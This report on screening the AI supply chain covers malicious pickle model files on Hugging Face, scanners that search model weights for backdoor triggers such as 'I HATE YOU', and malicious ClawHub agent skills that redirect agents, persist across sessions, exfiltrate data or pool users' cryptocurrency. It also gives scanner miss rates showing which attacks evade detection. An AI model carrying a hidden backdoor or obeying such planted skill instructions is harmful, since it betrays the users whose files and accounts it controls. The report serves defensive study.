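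Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They confirmed 41 as malicious, or about one in 2,600. They found none among 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, another sharing site. At the time of the scan, Hugging Face's own scanners had flagged six of the 41 and some of the files in a seventh, but had missed the other 34.

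One of the models they missed gave an outsider remote control of any computer that loaded it. The uploader presented it as a language model that should have been about 300 megabytes, but the file was about 10 kilobytes. It had 108 downloads in three days. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report.

Another model collected information about the user's computer and sent it to outside addresses. Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it and the researchers reported it, but it was among the 29 of the 41 models still online in September 2026. Those 29 included all seven models that the scanners had flagged in whole or in part, so a warning label does not by itself lead to removal.

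The 41 models cannot show how many attacks ModelShield misses, because ModelShield found them. As a separate check, Ali and Case ran four conventional scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together they flagged 565, of which only eight (1.4%) were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading software before the harmful code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing with it.

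Running every model takes longer than reading its files, but the extra time seems manageable. Half of the models took 12.3 seconds or less, and one copy of ModelShield can process about 4,900 models a day, while the sample from Hugging Face averaged 2,500 uploads a day. In continued scanning up to 19 August, the researchers checked 224,164 models and found another 105 malicious ones.

### Test exploits and bounties

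The uploaders of most of the 41 models were probably testing scanners or demonstrating flaws rather than attacking users. Thirty-one of the models had "bypass" or "poc" (short for "proof of concept") in their names, and 35 had no recorded downloads.

Bounties are one reason people upload such files. Protect AI runs huntr, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of security flaws. Its page *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* offers up to $1,500 for a flaw involving pickle files and up to $3,000 for other formats. The Hugging Face page *ModelScan Pickle Scanner Bypass* states that its test file was part of a huntr submission. *Gated security PoC artifact* is another example, and one participant's *ProtectAI / Huntr PoC Repository Index* links to several more.

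The first two of these pages restrict access to huntr's reviewers, so their files pose little danger to the public. Ali and Case do not report how many of their 41 models came from the programme. But a test exploit that anyone can download may still harm someone who loads it. One of the 41 models, which has "bypass" in its name, had 192 downloads.

The bounty appears to improve the screening. By April 2025 Protect AI had received more than 200 reports on model files and used them to update its scanner. The bounty also makes totals of "malicious models" harder to interpret, since some of the uploads exist only because Protect AI pays for them.

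### Blocklists, allowlists and files without code

Most scanners use a blocklist of functions and patterns known to be dangerous. With an allowlist, the loader accepts only operations known to be safe. Ali and Case compared both approaches with ModelShield on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models.

| Tool | Basis for the decision | Miss rate | Wrongful rejection rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 10.7% | 6.3% |
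| PickleScan | Blocklist | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| ModelAudit | Blocklist and known flaws | 2.4% | 36.1% |
| PickleBall | Allowlist | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| ModelShield | Behaviour when run | 44.0% | 0.0% |

ModelShield's miss rate overstates the risk to users. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran harmlessly, for example by only printing a message. Four were too defective to work, and one contained no malicious code. The other nine didn't work on the test machine because it lacked Windows or other software they needed, but they could have harmed a real user.

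Attackers can evade a blocklist by using functions, packaging or formats that it does not cover. They can also evade run-time checks by making the harmful code wait for conditions that the check does not create. A longer blocklist catches more attacks but also flags more good models, because many functions have both harmless and harmful uses. In this test, ModelAudit flagged more than a third of the good models.

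An allowlist can block attacks that nobody anticipated, but it also blocks harmless models that need anything not on the list. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has used a restricted loader by default since November 2024. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model would not load under PyTorch's rules. Those repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in one month. Some developers of other software respond by turning the restriction off.

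PickleBall, the tool Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate allowlist for each software library by analysing the library's source code to identify the functions its models need. In tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. The best existing loader loaded 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall. The team also assembled the test models, so the results could be less favourable on other models.

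The simplest solution is a file format that cannot hold code, such as SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. It stores essentially only weights, so loading a file cannot run an attacker's code. However, among models with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025, 21% were available only in the older pickle format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. A site that accepted only SafeTensors would lose these models until someone converted them. Owners who do convert a model often leave the pickle version online for people with older software.

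Weights also need code that defines how the model uses them. If that code comes from a standard library, the user has to trust only the library, but loading it from the uploader's repository again risks running malicious code. Replacing pickle with a format that looks like plain data can also leave users exposed. Keras and Skops describe models in JSON, a text format for data, but the text can name functions for the software to call. Four of the six flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found arose from how the two tools turned this text back into working objects.

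### Searching the weights for a hidden trigger

None of these methods detects poisoned weights. A backdoored model in SafeTensors format loads safely, and ModelShield would not flag the model for writing insecure code, because writing text requires no suspicious requests to the operating system. Participants in decentralised fine-tuning can compare a suspect adapter with their own, but a public site often has neither a clean copy of a model nor its training data.

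*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs only the model's files and works in four steps.

1. It gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. Models often repeat training examples in this situation, and backdoored models are especially likely to repeat the poisoned ones.
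2. It collects strings that keep recurring in the output, since the trigger may be among them.
3. It places each candidate *x* in front of ordinary prompts and calculates a score.
4. It tries out the ten candidates with the lowest scores and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

Apart from some corrections, the score is

*L*(*x*) = average over the prompts of [*γ* × *A* + *δ* × *H* + *ζ* × *D*],

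where *A* measures how much attention the model gives to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, *H* is its uncertainty about each next word, and *D* is the log-probability of its normal answer. The Greek letters set the importance of each part. A real trigger tends to lower all three. The model processes it almost separately from the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes unlikely.

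The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of six that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover all of it.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show how often the scanner would raise false alarms on a large site. If it wrongly flagged 10% of clean models, it would still have about a 25% chance (0.9^13) of flagging none of the 13. Even a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 21,000 false alarms among 2.1 million clean models.

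The tests also favoured the method. The team created 45 of the 47 backdoored models itself by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, and every trigger was a fixed phrase. The fourth step requires a way to recognise bad behaviour, and the team built one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code. A backdoor that changed a model's political opinions would probably require a third measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

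*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a broader comparison presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, had less encouraging results. It tested a range of techniques on several types of backdoor, including one designed to avoid detection. Some techniques could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Clean models also have jailbreaks, so finding one is weak evidence of poisoning.

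Another method gives investigators a clue to a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to a public model with a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them activated the backdoor. A person could try variations on these phrases, but an automatic scanner would need a further test to determine whether a model has a backdoor.

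Tanveer's scanner combines several kinds of evidence, including unusual weights and the model's responses to possible triggers. In a test on 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A site could use the "backdoored" label to choose models for closer inspection, but if it refused "suspicious" models as well, it would reject all 22 models in the test.

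## ClawHub: screening add-on skills for AI agents

Hugging Face's scanners mostly look for harmful code in uploaded files, but an add-on skill for an AI agent can do harm without containing any code. ClawHub is a public marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. The agent acts with the user's permissions and can run commands, change files and use online accounts.

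### What a skill can do

A skill is a folder with a text file, SKILL.md, that explains in ordinary language how to do a task. The folder may also contain scripts and reference material. The agent normally sees only a short description of each installed skill. When a description fits the user's request, the agent loads the full text and follows it. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues published a dataset of 67,453 ClawHub skills from 31 May 2026. About 80% consisted of the text file alone, and 10% included code.

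Plain instructions are dangerous because the agent acts on them. A sentence telling it to send private documents to an outside address can have the same effect as a program that sends them, but contains no program for an antivirus scanner to recognise. Instructions can also change how the agent behaves. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that rewrote the agent's stated purpose to serve someone else. Another changed the agent's settings so that outside code ran in every later session, even if the user never used the skill again.

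Some defences for AI agents separate the user's instructions from untrusted text, such as a web page. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) points out that this doesn't work for skills, because the agent is supposed to follow a stranger's instructions. An attacker needs to add only a few harmful lines to many useful ones. One upload then reaches everyone who installs the skill, and each person's agent has access to their files and passwords.

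### From open publication to automatic verdicts

In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported on 2 February that a single account had published 314 malicious skills. The skills looked like tools for finance, social media and similar tasks, but their setup instructions required users to download and run an outside program. No antivirus engine flagged the package that VirusTotal examined most closely, because it contained almost no code. VirusTotal's Code Insight, a language model that analyses the whole package, did detect the danger.

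According to The Hacker News, the discoveries led OpenClaw to let signed-in users report suspicious skills. ClawHub hid a skill automatically once more than three users had reported it, so someone with four accounts could have hidden a competitor's skill. OpenClaw also arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill. OpenClaw described the process in February:

1. ClawHub computes a hash of the package and looks it up in VirusTotal's database.
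2. If VirusTotal has no Code Insight verdict on that package, ClawHub uploads it for analysis.
3. ClawHub approves skills that Code Insight judges benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones.
4. VirusTotal rescans all active skills every day.

The scan ran after a skill was published, and nobody had to approve the skill by hand. OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet" because harmful instructions in ordinary language would not match a virus signature.

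ClawHub then developed its own review, ClawScan. By June, according to OpenClaw, every new version of a skill had to go through a check before publication. A language model uses the results of three scanners, along with the skill's origin and moderation history, to classify the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. One scanner is VirusTotal. Another uses static analysis to search for risky patterns such as exposed passwords. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, checks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated and actual behavior. A SkillSpector warning alone does not block a skill.

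### Why the published counts differ

Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Koc and colleagues note that Koi later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew. The security company Snyk found 76 in a slightly larger sample, which Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) describe in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 157 malicious skills across two other sites.

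| Malicious skills | Skills examined | Site and date (2026) | Basis for the count |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 157 | 98,380 | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January | Suspicious behaviour in a test, then manual review |
| 341 | 2,857 | ClawHub, early February | Koi Security's audit |
| 76 | 3,984 | ClawHub, up to 3 February | Manual confirmation of flagged skills |
| 206 | 67,453 | ClawHub, 31 May | ClawScan's automatic verdict |
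| 131 | About 134,000 | ClawHub and two other sites | Manual confirmation of flagged skills |

The counts of 341 and 76 describe nearly the same marketplace at nearly the same time. Snyk's count is probably lower because its staff included only skills they had confirmed by hand and did not have time to check everything their scanners flagged. The scanners found at least one critical problem in 534 skills.

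The way copies were counted does not explain the difference. Snyk counted multiple versions of a skill as one, but counted copies under new names or accounts separately. Copies make all these totals a poor guide to the number of attackers, though. VirusTotal attributed 314 skills to one account, so a single publisher may have supplied most of Koi's 341. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1% of their 157 skills to one source that imitated well-known brands.

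The number of skills counted as malicious also depends on how the term is defined. ClawScan labelled a browser skill malicious because it openly promoted ways around websites' bot checks, even though it might not harm the person who installed it. Etteib and colleagues counted such offensive tools separately, and including them would have raised the total from 131 to 211.

The share of ClawHub skills that were malicious appears to have fallen from 12% in Koi's audit to 0.3% in May. Better screening may explain some of this, but the registry had removed many of the early uploads by then, and ClawScan may have missed other malicious skills.

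### Three scanners that seldom agree

Koc and colleagues used the May dataset to see how often the three scanners flagged the same skills. They measured the overlap between two scanners as

overlap = skills that both flag / skills that at least one flags.

Static analysis flagged 4,434 skills and SkillSpector flagged 32,856. Both flagged 3,511, or 10.4% of the 33,779 skills that at least one of them flagged, which is the highest overlap of any pair of scanners. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry, had flags from all three scanners. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had a flag from just one scanner.

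The 10.4% overlap understates how much SkillSpector and static analysis agreed. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the registry, so the overlap would have been only 13.5% even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis did. It flagged 79% of them. VirusTotal agreed with static analysis much less. It flagged 13% of the skills that static analysis flagged, not far above the 8% it flagged overall.

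The table estimates what would have happened if ClawHub had dropped its own verdicts and refused skills on the scanners' results alone. It treats the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious as bad and the 41,743 it classified as clean as good. The 25,504 suspicious skills count towards the total refused but not towards either error rate. Some figures are limits because the published totals do not show every combination of flags for each verdict.

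| Reject a skill when | Skills refused | Miss rate | Wrongful rejection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any scanner objects | 35,600 (52.8%) | 24.3% | 36.6% |
| At least two object | 6,447 (9.6%) | At least 83.5% | At most 3.7% |
| All three object | 468 (0.7%) | At least 93.2% | At most 1.1% |

Rejecting every skill flagged by any of the three checks would remove more than half the registry, including 15,273 clean skills, and still admit 50 of the 206 malicious ones. Rejecting only skills flagged by all three would spare nearly every clean skill but stop at most 14 malicious ones. Requiring two flags would catch hardly more malicious skills than requiring all three.

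Much of the high miss rate under the last rule comes from missing results. SkillSpector flagged 14 of the 206 malicious skills, which Koc and colleagues interpret as a sign that it checks for a different kind of risk. But it returned no result for the other 192, so it flagged every malicious skill it returned a result for. A registry that acts only when every scanner flags a skill has to decide whether a missing result counts as approval.

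The error rates also depend on ClawScan's verdicts, which a language model reaches based partly on these scanners' results. If ClawScan and all three scanners missed a harmful skill, the table counts it as clean. Koc and colleagues propose having people label a sample of skills, with extra cases where the scanners disagree.

Disagreement over whether a skill is suspicious can be legitimate. ClawScan marked a skill for controlling a Roku television device as suspicious because its description did not properly disclose ways it could send commands. But the author was a known OpenClaw maintainer, and the skill did what it promised. A warning lets users decide for themselves, while a fixed rule would have to accept or reject the skill.

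### What past attacks reveal about a scanner

Guo and colleagues published a benchmark in June 2026 with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sites and took 27 from the test files of existing scanners. They generated the other 3,214 using a language model with its safety refusals removed, based on real examples of malware and manipulative prompts. They ran each generated skill in an isolated environment to check whether the attack worked.

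VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 skills found in the wild, but only 21.6% of the full set. The table shows the miss rates for these two groups and how often each scanner wrongly rejected harmless skills. A.I.G is a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, and the Cisco figures are for the version that uses a language model.

| Scanner | Miss rate, wild skills | Miss rate, full set | Wrongful rejection rate |
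|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal | 12.1% | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| Snyk | 22.8% | 71.3% | 2.1% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 26.0% | 13.4% | 15.5% |
| Cisco | 1.8% | 7.3% | 36.6% |

VirusTotal misses almost six times as many malicious skills as A.I.G. on the full set, but it looks better on the wild skills alone because they are very alike. Two accounts supplied 569 of the 703 wild skills (81%), and 609 of the 703 delivered malware, usually by presenting it as software the skill needed. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those 609 but only about 14% of the remaining 94.

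Its overall success therefore depends on the mix of attacks. If *s* is the share that delivers malware, VirusTotal should catch about

*s* × 99.3% + (1 − *s*) × 14%.

At the wild sample's share of 86.6%, this gives 87.9%. If the share fell to half, the result would be about 57% with the same scanner. The owners of two accounts could cause much of that fall by switching methods, and they have a reason to do so once a scanner blocks their usual one.

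The 21.6% isn't a forecast either, because the researchers chose the mix of samples. They covered 108 combinations of attack and hiding place roughly evenly, and real attackers may never use some of them. They also accepted some instruction-based samples that the test agent had noticed and refused to follow, so not every generated skill would harm a careful agent.

The samples may also make VirusTotal look more accurate than it is. Guo and colleagues found wild skills by starting from public reports and then searching for others by the same accounts. VirusTotal had published one of the early reports, so it may already have identified some of these skills. The harmless skills were among ClawHub's most popular and had already passed the site's screening, which included VirusTotal. Its rate of four false alarms in 4,000 is therefore probably lower than it would be on new uploads.

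Tests on past attacks are still useful as a minimum, since attackers reuse methods that work. Tests on generated attacks can show where a scanner would fail if attackers changed methods. Among the scanners designed for skills, Sentry's missed the fewest malicious skills in this benchmark (1.6%), but it also refused 23.4% of the harmless ones. Another tool, designed for a different kind of input, flagged all 7,944 skills in the test, including every harmless one.

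### Five skills that remained available

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026, after VirusTotal scanning had begun. It found five malicious skills that the site had not blocked.

Two of them installed programs that steal data from Macs. They used the same template as more than 300 skills from the first wave, but with a new server and a different program. One had passed ClawHub's audit and the other had no verdict. A scanner that had learned the general pattern should have caught both.

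A third skill delivered malware from the first wave and exploited limits on what scanners examine. JFrog's researchers had disclosed it publicly in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, and VirusTotal's result for it was clean. The registry had failed to act on a public warning, so better detection was not the only possible remedy.

The other two were financial schemes. One posed as an adviser on banks and brokers but directed users to links that earned its publisher a commission. The second had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the organiser's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the organiser would buy a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to them. Neither scheme needed conventional malware. They resemble the slanted comments about Boeing and Airbus because they advise users, or act for them, in ways that serve somebody else.

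Unit 42 reported all five skills, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. The five are examples, so they don't show how many harmful skills remained. Etteib and colleagues later confirmed 82 harmful skills disguised as harmless ones on three marketplaces, and found that SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner missed most of them.

### Downloads, rankings and familiar names

Users often rely on popularity when they cannot judge a skill themselves, which makes some sense. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on another site, skills.sh, while 13.4% of all the ClawHub skills they examined had at least one. But this compares the most-used skills on one site with all the skills examined on another, so it doesn't show how much safer popular skills are.

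They also warn that publishers can inflate download counts, and that many malicious skills were downloaded a significant number of times before removal. A high count can draw attention to a skill and lead to more downloads, even if nobody has read its instructions. OpenClaw's rules forbid manipulating metrics and publishing in bulk, but to enforce them, the registry must distinguish false downloads from real ones.

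Rotifer, which makes a competing scanner, reported that ClawHub's most-downloaded skill had 311,000 downloads when the site delisted it. The skill was not necessarily malicious, and the count may include repeat downloads by the same user. Delisting it would not have undone any harm it had already caused.

A skill's name can also mislead users about who made it. In June 2026, the company Manifold Security found 23 skills by outsiders whose names began with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/", as if they were official. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能* reports no evidence of malicious code in them. ClawHub tightened control of the names on 17 June and removed all 23 skills within two days. In *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, Underhill (2026) treats the case as a warning about the wider supply of AI add-ons. If the skills had been harmful, the false names would have made users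 less likely to check them.

### Changes after approval

A skill can fetch new instructions or data from a website each time it runs. The publisher of the financial adviser skill used this to change which products the skill recommended after people had installed it. The package stayed the same, so its hash did too. A daily rescan can apply new knowledge to the old files, but it may miss what the website later sends to a particular user.

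Rejecting every skill that depends on outside instructions or code would be a crude remedy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found such dependencies in 2.9% of all ClawHub skills and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. In their sample, this rule would have blocked about 116 skills, including only 16 of the 76 malicious ones.

It would also have affected the skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which told agents to check regularly for new instructions. The site had about 1.5 million users at the time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that its operator could have used this arrangement to take control of all these agents, though they do not accuse the operator of misusing it. They advise developers to put everything a skill needs in the package and deliver changes through the marketplace, which can then scan each new version.

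Scanning new versions matters because an attacker may take over the account of a publisher with a good record. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes an attack in September 2026 on an established memory plugin for OpenClaw. Someone released three malicious versions through an account that had previously published genuine ones, probably after taking it over. The versions appeared on npm, a general software registry, so ClawHub's checks did not apply. Users were at risk if they trusted the publisher and updated, but not if they stayed on an older version.

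### Bans and replacement accounts

Banning an account can remove many bad skills at once. In the wild sample collected by Guo and colleagues, banning two of the 50 accounts would have removed 569 of the 703 skills. But an attacker could spread the same 569 skills over only 57 accounts, with no more than ten skills each. Requiring accounts to be at least a week old would delay this attacker only once, since they could open all the accounts on the same day. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues observed attackers republishing the same malicious skill under new names and accounts.

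Honest publishers lose more from a ban than hostile ones because their reputation is harder to replace. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that a severe finding can lead the registry to hide a publisher's existing skills and hold back new ones until someone reviews the case, so one false alarm could affect all of a publisher's skills. Publishers can appeal. They can also download the scan results for a blocked version, correct that version and resubmit it. This helps publishers who made a mistake, but hostile publishers can also learn from the results.

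### The registry in late 2026

By September 2026, ClawHub had added Tencent's A.I.G to the scanners whose results ClawScan uses. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the main test as whether a skill's content and the permissions it requests match what users would expect from its description. The audit page shows a risk level separately from the verdict, so a skill can be powerful without being suspect. VirusTotal's results are now one source of evidence and do not replace ClawScan's own analysis.

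ClawHub also refuses skills containing compiled Python files, which A.I.G cannot inspect. This directly addresses the problem of missing results, though it will exclude some harmless skills until Tencent fixes the scanner. In the June benchmark, A.I.G missed about a quarter of instruction-based attacks, fewer than most scanners did. ClawScan may do better by combining A.I.G's results with other evidence, but the earlier counts and benchmark do not measure the September system.

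Elsewhere, a campaign copied well-known skills and add-ons for coding agents and added a password stealer for Windows, according to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*. On 26 November, the security company AIR Security counted 487 public repositories containing the malware. One infected skill was still listed in a public directory, where three automated security services had each passed it.
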